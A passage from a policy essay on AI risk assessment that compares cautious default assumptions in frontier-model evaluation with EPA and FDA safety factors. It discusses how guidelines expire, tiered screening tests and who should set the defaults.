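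This objection counts against precise estimates more than against defaults. The Food and Drug Administration's scientists had no detailed theory behind their safety factor of 100 either. But a default with little science behind it is mainly a policy choice, and whoever declares it should say so. The EPA often failed to do this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a compromise. Companies would define how much risk is too much and use that to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because they can evaluate those more reliably.

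### Can guidelines keep up with the models?

The EPA took nine years to finish the cancer guidelines it proposed in 1996. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Code's drafters wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between reviews.

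Fixed numbers would become outdated fastest. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to revise capability thresholds repeatedly, partly because society will adapt to AI. A rule for interpreting failed tests or ambiguous scores should last longer, since it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Assessors could also update the growth rate without rewriting the rule that uses it.

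Detailed rules can still prevent assessors from using better methods. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) links regulators' restraint to the view that prescriptive rules on evaluation are fragile and quickly become obsolete. Expiry dates would help, but it is safer to put them on clean results and on departures from the default than on the default itself. If a cautious default lapses before anyone has agreed on a replacement, assessors fall back on an unstated assumption, which may be zero risk. If clean results and departures expire instead, the default returns unless somebody renews the evidence against it. The default can stay in force during scheduled reviews.

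Expiry can also depend on events. Under the European Commission's Code, developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must normally update their report. A new tool or a serious incident could therefore reopen an assessment before any fixed date.

Cautious defaults could also leave testers with more alarms than they can investigate. Raman and colleagues cite a proposal to screen models with cheap public question sets and have specialists probe only the models whose scores suggest a high potential for misuse. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also recommends testing in tiers and reserving the most rigorous and costly tests for some models. As with untested chemicals, the first stage has to be cautious, so developers should send models on for further testing at scores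 well below the level that worries them.

The screening tests must also distinguish between models. The best models solve about 93% of Cybench, a well-known set of hacking problems, so a screen based on it would send all the leading models to the specialists, though it could still clear many weaker ones.

### Who would write the defaults?

Developers would probably write the first defaults themselves, and they could choose lenient ones. California's law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues point out. A company could therefore declare a default that untested abilities are absent, apply it faithfully and break no shared standard. Existing frameworks give reason for concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 20% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the company had not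 explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

Publication would at least let outsiders compare one company's defaults with another's. A common minimum would be a stronger measure than publication alone. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for capability thresholds and would let any company adopt stricter thresholds. An outside body could set a similar minimum for defaults and decide on requests to depart from it. Developers would supply the evidence, as pesticide makers do for the EPA. Evaluators working inside a company could check whether its staff had followed the declared rules, but the outside body would still need legal powers to act on the evaluators' findings.
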